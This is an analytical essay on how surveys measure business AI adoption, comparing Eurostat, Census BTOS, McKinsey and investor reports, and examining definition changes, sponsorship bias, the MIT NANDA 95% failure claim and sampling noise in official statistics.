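Eurostat gives firms a list of AI uses to choose from, so they don't have to decide for themselves what AI is. The list covers text analysis, speech recognition, the generation of text or code, image recognition, machine learning for data analysis, the automation of workflows or decisions, and machines such as robots and drones that move on their own. In 2025 Eurostat added an eighth item, the generation of pictures, video or sound. The list reminds people of uses they might forget, but Eurostat has to update it as the technology changes. Until 2025 a firm that used AI only to make images could be recorded as a non-user, so a little of the rise in the EU's adoption rate, from 14% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, may come from the extra item.

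According to the St. Louis Fed, 35% of EU firms that use AI say they use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising the business, 23% for accounting and only 21% for production. Bick and colleagues calculate that the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production.

They used this pattern to estimate what Eurostat's approach would have found in the United States. Early in 2025, about 7% of American firms used AI in production, compared with 4% in the EU. Across European countries, use in production and use for any purpose are closely correlated (0.86), and a US production rate of 7% would correspond to 34% for any purpose. That would put American firms level with Dutch ones, near the top of the European range. But when the Census Bureau asked in November about use in any business function, it found only half that share.

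Bick and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap between the Eurostat and BTOS figures. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but a similar gap remains when BTOS leaves them out too. Bick and colleagues put more weight on Eurostat's list of technologies. In the winter of 2023–24 the Census Bureau tried its own list of 18 technologies, which produced higher rates than the standard question even though it still covered only production. The two-week limit in BTOS may also make American respondents stricter about what they count as use. The surveys also differ in who is meant to answer. The European questionnaire is meant for the head of IT, or the owner or managing director of a small firm, while BTOS names no particular respondent.

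The projection may also be too high. European respondents see production as one of seven purposes, so they can report marketing separately. Americans had only one question, and some may have answered yes because they had nowhere else to report using AI. The later Census figures support this. The 10% who said yes to the old question equal 58% of the 17.3% who said yes to the new one. But in the supplement, only 52% of AI-using firms reported even the most common function, sales and marketing, and production was among the rarest. Many of the earlier yes answers must therefore have referred to something broader than production in the European sense.

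Such an error would greatly change the projection. Using the October production rate of 10% instead of 7% raises the projected rate for any purpose from 34% to 45.4%, almost four points for each point of production use. If the old BTOS question overstated production use by two points, the 34% would be nearly eight points too high. The rate under Eurostat's definition was probably above 17% at the end of 2025, but 34% is a weak basis for a forecast.

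A forecaster who ignored the wording could wrongly conclude that European firms were ahead of American ones, because the EU's 20% for early 2025 is higher than the 17% BTOS found that November. On the one question both surveys asked, about production, American firms led by 7% to 4%. American workers also led, by 43% to 32%, when Bick and colleagues asked workers in the US and six European countries the same question early in 2026.

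A shared definition doesn't guarantee similar results, though. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about much the same technologies as Eurostat, and found that 65% of German firms used AI, compared with Eurostat's 26%. The odds of a firm using AI differ by a factor of five between the two surveys, far more than they changed when the Census Bureau reworded its question. The executive survey came later and gives large firms more weight. Its organisers also asked executives about their own AI use before asking about the firm's, which Bick and colleagues suspect may have led them to confuse the two. Bick and colleagues suggest testing this by running the survey without the personal question.

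### "Super Intelligence or SI"

The Census Bureau changed its wording again in October 2026, this time for political reasons. In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. The meaning was supposed to stay the same, since the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

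Since 19 October, the Bureau has asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in any business function. The Bureau's only explanation, which Willison found on the survey's information page, is that it updated the wording because of Executive Order 14434.

The new name could lower the rate. In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, and a shop owner who skips the words in brackets might well say they don't use it. But the Bureau also changed the examples, which could raise the rate. It replaced a list made up mostly of techniques, such as natural language processing, with tasks that a manager would recognise, including data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service, forecasting, pricing and quality control.

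The new wording has caused no visible shift so far. Kent Applied's table shows 24.6% for the last round with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two with the new. The businesses in those two rounds had last answered twelve weeks earlier, when the question still said AI, so the fairest comparison is with the results from that time. Over those twelve weeks, the rate rose by 2.4 points for the first round and 2.6 for the second, compared with an average twelve-week rise of about 2.8 points in the four rounds before the change. The difference is small for a survey whose national rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two rounds early in 2026.

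Comparing two rounds can't rule out a change of less than about one percentage point, and the new name and new examples may have pushed the reported rate in opposite directions. Results for single industries are even less certain. The rate in health care and social assistance dropped from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed, but the drop may not be due to the new wording. The same series had jumped from 18.1% to 21.4% in two weeks the previous November with no change in the question, and Goldschlag puts the standard error for a sector at one to three points.

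### McKinsey's four definitions

McKinsey has changed its definition of AI use three times since 2017. It publishes the results as one line on a chart, with the definitions in a footnote.

| Survey years | Definition of AI use | Adoption rate among respondents' organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Using AI in a core part of the business, or at scale | 20% |
| 2018–2019 | Embedding at least one AI capability in business processes or products | 47%, 58% |
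| 2020–2024 | Having adopted AI in at least one function | 50%, 56%, 50%, 55%, then 72% and 78% in two surveys in 2024 |
| 2025–2026 | Regularly using AI in at least one function | 88%, 89% |

The largest rise in reported AI use came when McKinsey first changed its definition. Between 2017 and 2018, it stopped requiring use in a core part of the business or at scale and began to accept a single AI capability. The odds of AI use rose 3.5-fold between those years, but only 1.6-fold the following year, when the definition stayed the same. Much of the 2018 increase therefore probably came from the looser wording.

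The fall from 58% to 50% in 2020 also coincides with a new definition, but the new wording may not have caused it. The rate fell almost as much in 2022, from 56% to 50%, under the same definition. McKinsey's series can evidently move by six points for other reasons, such as a different mix of respondents.

The rise from 55% in 2023 to 72% in early 2024 is better evidence of real growth, because the definition did not change, the odds roughly doubled, and generative AI was spreading quickly at the time. The next large rise, from 78% to 88% in 2025, is harder to interpret because the wording changed from adoption to regular use. "Adopted" implies a decision by the organisation, while "using" can include employees who have started using chatbots on their own, even though regular use sounds stricter. A manager at the estate agency might therefore have said no in 2024 and yes in 2025.

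From 2017 to 2026, the AI adoption rate in McKinsey's surveys rose by about 3.5 in log-odds. Nearly half of the net rise occurred in the three years when the definition changed. Some of that increase was surely real, but anyone who fits a growth curve to the whole series would be treating all of it as the spread of AI.

### Pilots, scaling and agents

McKinsey's 2017 definition of using AI is closer to its current measure of scaling AI than to its current measure of use. Among organisations that use AI, 38% were scaling it in 2025 and 44% in 2026, or about 33% and 39% of all organisations surveyed. The closest available comparison over nine years is therefore a rise from 20% to about 39%, which is substantial but much smaller than the rise from 20% to 89% on the published chart. The match isn't exact, because a company could qualify in 2017 by using AI in one core part of the business without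 having scaled it.

The other 56% of AI-using organisations in 2026 were still experimenting (22%) or piloting (34%). A company can therefore count towards the 89% while still testing whether AI is useful to it. A year earlier, 32% were experimenting and 30% piloting, so the main change was a shift from experiments to later stages. In log-odds, the scaling measure grew about two and a half times as fast as the nearly saturated headline rate.

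Scaling has its own weakness as a measure, because respondents have to judge what it means. Forty-seven per cent said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, while 44% said the same of AI as a whole. Since chatbots are a kind of AI, the share scaling AI should be at least as high. Some respondents presumably applied a stricter standard to the whole company than to one tool.

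The figures for agents depend even more on the wording. About two in ten respondents reported scaling agents across their organisation. The share reporting that they were scaling agents in one or more functions was 40% at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller organisations it was 22%, almost unchanged. Respondents may also disagree about what an agent is. McKinsey's definition covers an office chatbot that searches a company's files, writes a summary and emails it to a client, but many of its users would still call it a chatbot.

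## Do the publishers' commercial interests shape the results?

Many of the organisations that decide what counts as AI use also earn money from AI. McKinsey, Deloitte and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) sell advice on AI projects, and IBM sells AI products. Venture capital firms own shares in AI developers, and those shares gain value when customers and other investors believe the developers are winning. Academic researchers may also have a technology to promote.

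A publisher's commercial interest can influence whom it surveys, what it asks, what it puts in the headline, and whether it publishes at all. Deloitte left out companies without AI, for example, and McKinsey counts a company that is only piloting AI as a user. A publisher could have good reasons for either choice, so the choice alone doesn't show a commercial motive.

Selective publication is harder to detect. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in the AI developer Anthropic, usually reports on the business market for AI once a year. In July 2025 it issued an extra mid-year report announcing that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Nothing suggests that Menlo would have withheld a result in OpenAI's favour, but readers would not have noticed if it had, because they weren't expecting a mid-year report.

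### Two investors and two market leaders

Menlo's next annual report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on large language models (LLMs), OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Seven weeks later, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, published *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which put OpenAI's share at about 56%.

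Their text gives no share for Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports, based on a16z's charts, that the executives expected OpenAI to have a 53% share in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. Wang and colleagues describe Anthropic's share as rising, so it was presumably below 18% at the time.

| | Menlo Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz |
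|---|---|---|
| Investment | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Respondents | 495 US decision-makers at companies using AI | 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, that had deployed AI |
| Company size | Not stated, but the weights cover enterprises and startups | Revenue of at least $500 million; more than half had over 10,000 employees |
| Survey dates | 7–25 November 2025 | Not stated; published 30 January 2026 |
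| Meaning of "share" | Estimated spending through APIs | "Wallet share" of LLM spending |
| OpenAI | 27% | about 56% |
| Anthropic | 40% | probably below 18% |

The surveys' dates explain little of the difference between their results. Wang and colleagues report that 46% of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so at least some of their respondents must have answered after Menlo's survey closed. Both firms found Anthropic gaining ground, so timing alone should have made the later survey more favourable to Anthropic.

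The samples matter more. Wang and colleagues left out startups that make AI coding tools. These companies buy access to models in bulk and build it into their products. Anthropic is especially strong in coding, where Tully and colleagues put its market share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%.

Differences between the samples can explain the whole gap between a16z's and Menlo's results only if large companies account for a small part of the spending, but Wang and colleagues say they chose large enterprises because most IT budgets are there. Suppose a16z's shares are right for large companies and Menlo's are right for the whole market. If large companies account for 20% of all spending, other customers must spend about 46% of their money on Anthropic and 20% on OpenAI, which is close to Menlo's split for coding. If large companies account for 40%, the others must spend 55% on Anthropic and only 8%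 on OpenAI, which is hard to believe. Above 48%, OpenAI's share among the others would have to be negative.

### What "share" means

Menlo counts only spending through an API, the connection that lets a company's own software send requests to a model. It puts subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work in another category, which also includes Microsoft Copilot. Tully and colleagues estimate that businesses spent $7.2 billion on that category. Wang and colleagues don't say whether their executives counted subscriptions as LLM spending.

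If executives counted subscriptions, OpenAI could rank ahead of Anthropic. Menlo estimates the API market at $12.5 billion, so its shares imply about $5.0 billion for Anthropic and $3.4 billion for OpenAI. If half of the $7.2 billion went to ChatGPT Enterprise and executives counted that half, OpenAI's share would rise from 27% to 43% and Anthropic's would fall from 40% to 31%. This would close more than half of the 29-point gap between the two estimates of OpenAI's share. However, Wang and colleagues report spending on AI applications separately, so some executives may have left subscriptions out.

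Menlo also changed its own definition. In July, Menlo Ventures gave Anthropic a 32% share and OpenAI 25%, and stated in a footnote that the shares measured usage, "not spend". Respondents had reported how much of their AI work ran on each model, and Menlo had weighted the answers by the scale of each application. In December, it used the same question and weights, checked the results against published financial figures where it could, and called the results shares of spending. The two measures can differ considerably because developers charge different prices.

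### Customers, payments and revenue

OpenAI is clearly ahead of Anthropic in counts of customers. In a16z's survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues also cite data provider Yipit's panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, of which about 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. Ramp's payment index also counts paying businesses, regardless of how much they spend.

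None of these counts contradicts Menlo, because a developer with fewer customers can still earn more. With Yipit's customer numbers, Menlo's shares would require the average Anthropic customer to spend about 2.3 times as much as the average OpenAI customer. The a16z figures would require the average OpenAI customer to spend at least 1.75 times as much as the average Anthropic customer. Only total payments to each developer from both large and small buyers could show which is right.

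Anthropic's accounts provide a partial check. Its 2025 revenue from all products was nearly $4.6 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), an article on Reuters' review of the draft prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. That is less than the $5.0 billion that Menlo's figures imply for the API alone. Sales through cloud companies don't explain the shortfall. Anthropic reports those sales gross, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026), so its revenue already includes the full price that customers paid.

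Menlo must therefore have overestimated Anthropic's share, the size of the market, or both, unless its figures describe the pace of spending late in the year. If the $12.5 billion is right, Anthropic's share was at most 37%. If just over a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from subscriptions, its API revenue was no higher than Menlo's estimate for OpenAI. But if Menlo overestimated every developer's sales in the same proportion, its estimates of market share could still be right.

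The prospectus also shows that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Reuters didn't name them. If they were coding startups, a16z's survey design would have excluded them. Taking about $1.1 billion out of Menlo's estimate would cut Anthropic's share to 34% and raise OpenAI's to 30%.

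Sampling and definitions could thus explain the different rankings and perhaps most of the gap. Costa, who works at the IT services company HCLTech, agrees that the surveys measure different things, but argues that the remaining difference favors the company each investor has a stake in. That is true, but it is weak evidence of bias, because when two rival investors disagree about which company leads, there is an even chance that each will favor its own by luck alone. An investor may also have bought its stake because it was already seeing many customers choose that company.

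The investors' reports give similar combined shares for the three largest developers, 88% in Menlo's and an expected 89% in a16z's, and both show Anthropic gaining at OpenAI's expense. A forecaster can use those findings with more confidence than either firm's ranking.

### The claim that 95% of AI projects fail

A publisher's interests can also favour bad news. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, July 2025) reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Its authors belonged to Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and designs protocols that let AI agents find and work with one another. Newspapers soon reported the finding as 95% of AI pilots failing, and the report unsettled investors.

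The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. An early Fortune story (2025) instead reported 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees. The closest thing to a source for the 95% figure is a chart showing how far organisations had progressed with two kinds of tool.

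| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose LLMs, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| AI built for a specific task or embedded in other systems | 60% | 20% | 5% |

If every percentage is a share of all organisations, as the text suggests, the 5% cannot be a success rate for pilots, because four-fifths of the organisations never piloted a task-specific tool. On that reading, a quarter of those that did pilot one succeeded, compared with 80% of those that piloted a general-purpose tool. Challapally and colleagues add to the confusion by applying the 5% to organisations in one sentence, to pilots in another and to custom tools in a third.

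The sample is also too small for such a precise figure. Five per cent of 52 organisations is about three. Even if the researchers had picked the 52 at random, three successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 16%.

Their definition of success doesn't support "zero return" either. For the chart, a task-specific tool succeeded only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved a modest amount of time would count as a failure. In the appendix, the researchers instead define success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable results, and say they measured returns six months after each pilot. Their research ended in June 2025, so a pilot that finished after December 2024 could not have produced six months of results. They acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems. The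 appendix also lists an interview question about whether the organisation had seen a measurable return from any generative AI project, but the report doesn't give the number who answered yes.

Project NANDA stood to gain from the conclusion. Challapally and colleagues blame the failures mainly on AI tools that don't learn or remember, recommend agents that do, and name NANDA's own protocol among the frameworks that will determine which suppliers succeed. They also warn companies that time is running out to choose a supplier. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) pointed out this incentive but found no indication that NANDA had skewed the results.

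Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, read the report several times and couldn't find where the 95% came from. He called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report (Raynovich, 2025, *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*). Zava later tried to reconstruct the figure and couldn't (2026, *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*).

Some of the critics have commercial interests of their own. Raynovich's research firm, Futuriom, was building a database of company AI projects, and he cites more than 130 of them as evidence that AI pays. He admits that the collection is biased because the firm looks for successes. Another critical article, *The MIT Nanda "Gen AI Divide"*, cites its author's experience with over 250 companies at the firm Paid, but those companies are no more representative. Tully and colleagues mention the 95% figure at the start of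 Menlo's report and then present their own data as evidence of a boom. The objections to NANDA's arithmetic are sound regardless of the critics' interests, but we can't get a better failure rate from collections of successful customers.

The report does support the narrower conclusion that, in early 2025, few of the organisations NANDA spoke to had a custom AI tool they credited with a large effect. But the report gives forecasters no usable estimate of how often pilots fail.

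### Sponsorship effects in medicine

Researchers have studied the effects of sponsorship most thoroughly in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, compared drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. For example, if 50% of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would. Differences in standard measures of study quality, such as whether doctors and patients knew who was getting which treatment, did not explain the effect.

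A 2006 study by Stephan Heres and colleagues is a closer parallel to the dispute between Menlo and a16z. They examined 33 company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug, so either of two drugs could appear better depending on who had paid for the trial. They pointed to choices about doses, which patients to admit and how to report the results as possible reasons.

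The medical evidence shows that sponsors can influence results through ordinary design choices, without inventing data. Publishers of AI surveys have at least as much freedom, because they can usually choose their own definitions and don't have to register a plan in advance. But the percentages from medical trials can't be used to correct AI surveys, because adoption surveys estimate how common something is rather than comparing treatments. There also seems to be no comparable research on market surveys.

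### What the publishers disclose

In its code, the American Association for Public Opinion Research asks researchers to disclose who paid for a survey and who conducted it, the question wording, the population, how they recruited the sample, the dates, the number of respondents, the weighting and the main limitations. The table applies some of these requirements to the three reports.

| | Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | MIT NANDA |
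|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's interest | An asterisk beside Anthropic's name, explained at the end | Stated near the start | NANDA's work described in the appendix |
| Who collected the answers | An unnamed research firm | An unnamed supplier of expert interviews | The project itself |
| Recruitment | Not described | Selected from the supplier's database; not random | Interviews and four conferences |
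| Dates | 7–25 November 2025 | Not stated | January–June 2025 |
| Question wording | Not published | Not published | Interview questions published |

Wang and colleagues at a16z are the most open about their stake. They write "we are investors in OpenAI" before giving any results, and they warn in a note at the end that their sample may over-represent companies that are advanced in AI. Menlo discloses its stake in Anthropic with an asterisk at an early mention of the company, but not in the paragraphs that announce Anthropic's 40% share, so a reader who goes straight to the market shares could easily miss it. Menlo is clearer than a16z, though, about its dates and what its shares measure.

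A forecaster can use disclosures to judge which way a result might lean, but not by how much. People who repeat the result also tend to leave the disclosures out. Challapally and colleagues list several possible biases in their sample and warn that organisations defined success differently, but few of the people who quoted the 95% figure mentioned these limitations.

### Unflattering results

Publishers with an interest in AI sometimes report results that seem to go against that interest. McKinsey reported that the share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to profit had barely changed in a year. Wang and colleagues have a stake in OpenAI, but they reported that Anthropic had made the largest gains of any leading developer and was ahead in software development. They also found that returns on AI were less dramatic than discussion on social media suggested.

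Sometimes news coverage, rather than the publisher, distorts a survey's results. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, only a quarter of respondents had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) reported this as a success rate for pilots, which is a different and gloomier claim.

These examples suggest that publishers do not simply suppress bad news. They are weaker evidence of neutrality, because disappointing results can help sell advice. BCG's *From GenAI Ambition to Enterprise Value* reports that only a minority of more than 500 companies get measurable value from generative AI, and attributes the difference to the quality of execution, which companies can hire BCG to improve. A consultancy may benefit most from finding that nearly everyone uses AI but few use it well. A finding that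 many companies could safely ignore AI would be stronger evidence of independence.

The adoption rate is harder to check for bias than market shares are. Menlo and a16z have opposing stakes, so a forecaster can compare their market-share figures. But consultancies, vendors and investors all benefit when AI appears widespread, so similarly high adoption rates across several industry surveys don't independently confirm one another.

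Surveys by organisations that don't sell AI are a better test, and they suggest that reported adoption can be high even without a commercial interest. In the Atlanta Fed's November 2025 sample, for example, 69% of firms reported using AI.

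## How reliable are the official statistics?

Statistical offices don't sell AI, and they publish their methods in far more detail than consultancies do, so forecasters tend to check other adoption rates against the official ones. Official surveys also have errors, though, and in autumn 2025 investors and journalists concluded from Census figures that corporate AI use was slumping, when the figures were too noisy to show that.

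### How BTOS works

Each year the Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses from its Business Register, a list of American employers. It picks the same percentage from each combination of industry and state, then splits the sample into six groups of about 200,000. Every two weeks it invites one group to answer 24 questions online, so each business gets an invitation every twelve weeks. According to Allen, about 20,000 businesses answered in each of the last four rounds of 2025.

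The Bureau publishes the results quickly. It collected one round from 5 to 18 October 2026 and released it on 22 October, as Willison notes. To publish this fast, it leaves out late answers and doesn't edit the rest, so careless or contradictory answers stay in the data.

The sample represents American firms in general well but includes few big companies. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that BTOS, unlike many Census surveys, does not give large businesses a higher chance of selection. Companies that operate in several industries count towards the national rate but not towards any industry's rate, and companies that operate in several states are likewise left out of the state rates. The industry figures therefore omit some of the largest and most complex companies, which are probably among the heaviest users of AI.

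The survey also misses new firms. The Bureau drew the sample it used from July 2025 to July 2026 from the 2023 register, so a company founded in 2024 could not appear. Bonney and colleagues found that young firms use AI more than older ones, so leaving out the newest firms probably makes the national rate a little too low.

### Who answers

The survey is voluntary. The response rate averaged about 16% when the Bureau ran its first AI supplement in the winter of 2023–24, and had dropped to about 10% by the second, two years later. To compensate, the Bureau gives more weight to responses from the kinds of firm that reply least, but it uses only three size groups (up to four employees, five to 19, and 20 or more), so a firm with 25 employees can stand in for one with 25,000.

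The most recent national adoption rate is 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, in Kent Applied's table of Census results. The true rate would be 40% if firms that use AI were half as likely to reply as those that don't, and 14% if they were twice as likely. Nothing suggests a bias that large in either direction, since only two of the 24 regular questions are about AI. For a forecaster interested in growth, the drop in the response rate is more worrying than its level. If the firms that stopped replying were mostly those with no use for AI, measured adoption would have risen even if actual adoption hadn't.

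The Bureau reaches most businesses through email addresses they gave for its other surveys, and these nearly always belong to the company rather than to a particular site. When it tested the original AI questions, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and knew little about the company's technical plans. The tests suggested that such people would choose "do not know", and 10 to 11% of respondents did so in late 2025. The share was still similar in health care and social assistance in the last round before the October 2026 change of name, when 27.6% of businesses said yes and 63.0% said no, leaving 9.4%.

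The Census Bureau includes firms that answer "do not know" in the total when it calculates its AI adoption rate. Bonney and colleagues explain that a firm planning to use AI may be unsure whether it has already begun, and that some firms answer "do not know" about current use but "yes" about the next six months. Studies based on the Bureau's older Annual Business Survey left out firms that answered "do not know", which raises the rate, so a forecaster has to recalculate one of the two rates before comparing them.

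### Noise from round to round

To estimate sampling error, the Census Bureau divides the sample into ten parts and recalculates each result ten times, leaving out a different part each time. The more the ten recalculated results vary, the larger the standard error. The Bureau warns that the standard error measures only the variation from random sampling, not systematic bias.

Sampling error is large enough to mislead anyone who follows the survey every two weeks. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, the national rate rose by 7.3 points, but of the 23 changes from one round to the next, five were declines and four were zero. The changes varied around their average by about 0.56 points, which implies a typical error of 0.4 points in each round. That is about 1.4 times what a simple random sample of 20,000 would produce. Unequal weights probably account for part of the difference,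 and the rotation of the six groups may account for another part, since each round surveys different businesses from the one before.

It is safer to compare each group with its own results twelve weeks earlier. The table shows this comparison for Kent Applied's national figures, in the rounds that used the same question and the same yearly sample.

| Group, in order of survey | November 2025 to January 2026 | Twelve weeks later | Twenty-four weeks later |
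|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 17.7% | 19.1% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 18.2% | 19.8% | 21.7% |
| 6 | 18.9% | 19.8% | 21.5% |

All twelve comparisons show a rise. The largest fall in the series, from 18.9% to 17.5% in February 2026, occurred when the survey moved from the sixth group back to the first, whose rate had risen slightly since November. Averaging six rounds also helps because it covers every group once. The national chart in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) averages four rounds, which reduces the noise but leaves a different mix of groups in each average.

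### The study of 117,000 businesses

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper by Census economists, combines all six groups. The Bureau added its AI supplement to the regular questionnaire from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses replied. If firms with at least 250 employees made up their usual 2.2% of replies, the paper had about 2,600 replies from them, compared with about 440 in a single round. The larger sample makes it the best official source on how AI use varies among American firms, despite the low response rate.

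The two headline rates, 18% of firms and 32% when weighted by employment, are poor measures of how extensively each firm uses AI. The supplement is a better measure because it covered 15 business functions. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. The other 43% are only about 8% of all American firms. The most common function was sales and marketing, followed by strategy and business development (45% of AI-using firms) and IT (41%).

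The economists found a similar pattern in workers' tasks. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About two-thirds of firms used it for three tasks or fewer. Most firms (66%) used AI only to assist with tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

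An economic model like the OECD's requires the share of firms using AI systematically in core functions, so 8% is a more sensible starting point than 18%. It is still only a rough guide, because the number of functions doesn't measure how heavily a firm uses AI in each one. A software company that writes nearly all its code with AI might report one function, while a shop that tries a chatbot for marketing, hiring, accounts and customer emails would report four.

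### The chart that seemed to show a retreat

In September 2025 Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, published a chart of BTOS results by firm size. The six-round average for firms with more than 250 employees fell from just under 14% to 12% over the summer. Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* describes this as both a decline in adoption and "a slowdown", but if adoption were only slowing, it would still be rising.

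Most of the coverage chose the gloomier interpretation. Fortune (2025) called it a "reversal", and Kahn (2025), in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, included the figures in "mounting data" that the bubble might be about to burst. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* was more careful, calling the fall small and perhaps temporary, but it also quoted the finance professor Arpit Gupta as saying that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies* also said that fewer businesses were using AI tools, but the national rate across all firms grew by 68% in the year to September.

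Fortune also seems to have mixed up two series. It reported that 3.7% of large firms had adopted AI in September 2023, but Bonney and colleagues give that figure as the national rate. They estimate that the rate among firms with at least 250 employees was about 7% that winter.

The decline in Apollo's chart was based on very few answers. With about 440 large firms in a round and a true rate of 12%, simple random sampling would give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the large-firm figures have the same extra noise as the national ones, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the highest and lowest of six rounds would typically differ by 5.5 points by chance alone. Voronoi, a data graphics site, published single-round figures from the same data that fell six points, from 15% in early June to 9% in mid-August. A moving average makes such swings smaller but also makes them last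 longer. When a round at 9% replaces one at 15%, the six-round average drops by one point, about half the fall in Apollo's chart.

The Bureau also replaced its entire sample of businesses on 14 July 2025, between the June peak and the August low, as its timetable required. By mid-August, three of the six rounds in the average came from the new businesses. The Bureau's invitation method could have added to the difference. A business may get its first invitation by letter, but all later ones come by email, so a new sample can bring in the kinds of respondents who had dropped out of the old one.

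Large firms may still have paused their expansion of AI use that summer. Allen found that growth had slowed around the second quarter in most of the five big industries he examined, though finance was an exception, growing 127% in the year to September. But readers could not tell from the chart whether large companies had paused or whether several samples had come out low by chance and the sample had then changed.

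The chart also covered only AI used in production, because the Bureau had not yet widened its question. A manufacturer that ended an AI experiment on the factory floor and gave its marketing staff a chatbot could have changed its answer from yes to no. Large firms' rate jumped under the wider question, so the chart had probably missed more than half of the large firms using AI.

The Economist repeated the misreading in late November, when it wrote that adoption had "fallen sharply at the largest businesses" and that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy". The government shutdown had delayed publication of the results it cited until 20 November, but the Bureau had finished collecting the answers in early October. The Economist also estimated that the share of Americans "using AI at work", weighted by employment, had fallen by a point to 11%. That figure measured the share who worked for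 firms that used AI in production, and it was far below the RPS rate of 41% for workers' own use.

Large companies then pulled further ahead. By Willison's calculations, their six-round average rose from around 30% at the start of 2026 to 40.7% in October, a gain of almost 0.5 in log-odds in a little over eight months, compared with about 0.33 for all firms. Because the survey question changed, it is impossible to say exactly what happened in the autumn of 2025, but no lasting decline followed. A forecaster who had cut a projection of business demand for AI because of the chart would have moved it in the wrong direction.

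### Eurostat and the UK government's survey

Eurostat's adoption rate comes from surveys by national statistical offices, each with its own sample of firms with ten or more employees. The same cut-off would exclude most American firms, since about 57% have fewer than five employees, but it would hardly change the American adoption rate. In October 2026, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 22.1% of those with ten to 19. The smallest firms also had a higher rate than slightly larger ones in the winter of 2023–24, so this seems to be a real feature of American business rather than an accident of one survey round. Anyone applying Eurostat's rate to all European firms would need to know whether the same pattern holds in Europe.

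The EU rate of 20% is for early 2025. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article written with the help of AI, reports that a European Commission briefing of October 2026 put adoption at about three in ten enterprises. If that is Eurostat's measure, the odds of AI use have risen about 1.7-fold since early 2025. But the article doesn't identify the survey behind the number, so a forecaster should not add it to Eurostat's series until the source is clear.

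When a technology spreads this fast, the main weakness of annual surveys is that their results go out of date. The American rate rose by nearly eight percentage points in the year to November 2026, so a figure from the previous autumn would have been far too low. But annual surveys can ask harder questions. Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues argue in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (2025) that statistical offices need both quick surveys to follow rapid change and large ones to record the details.

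Detailed questions can also become outdated. Dinlersoz and colleagues recall that the Census Bureau added self-checkout to its 2017 Economic Census because the machines seemed certain to spread through supermarkets. Some chains later removed them, and Amazon opened shops with no checkout. Eurostat's list of AI technologies needs regular updating for the same reason.

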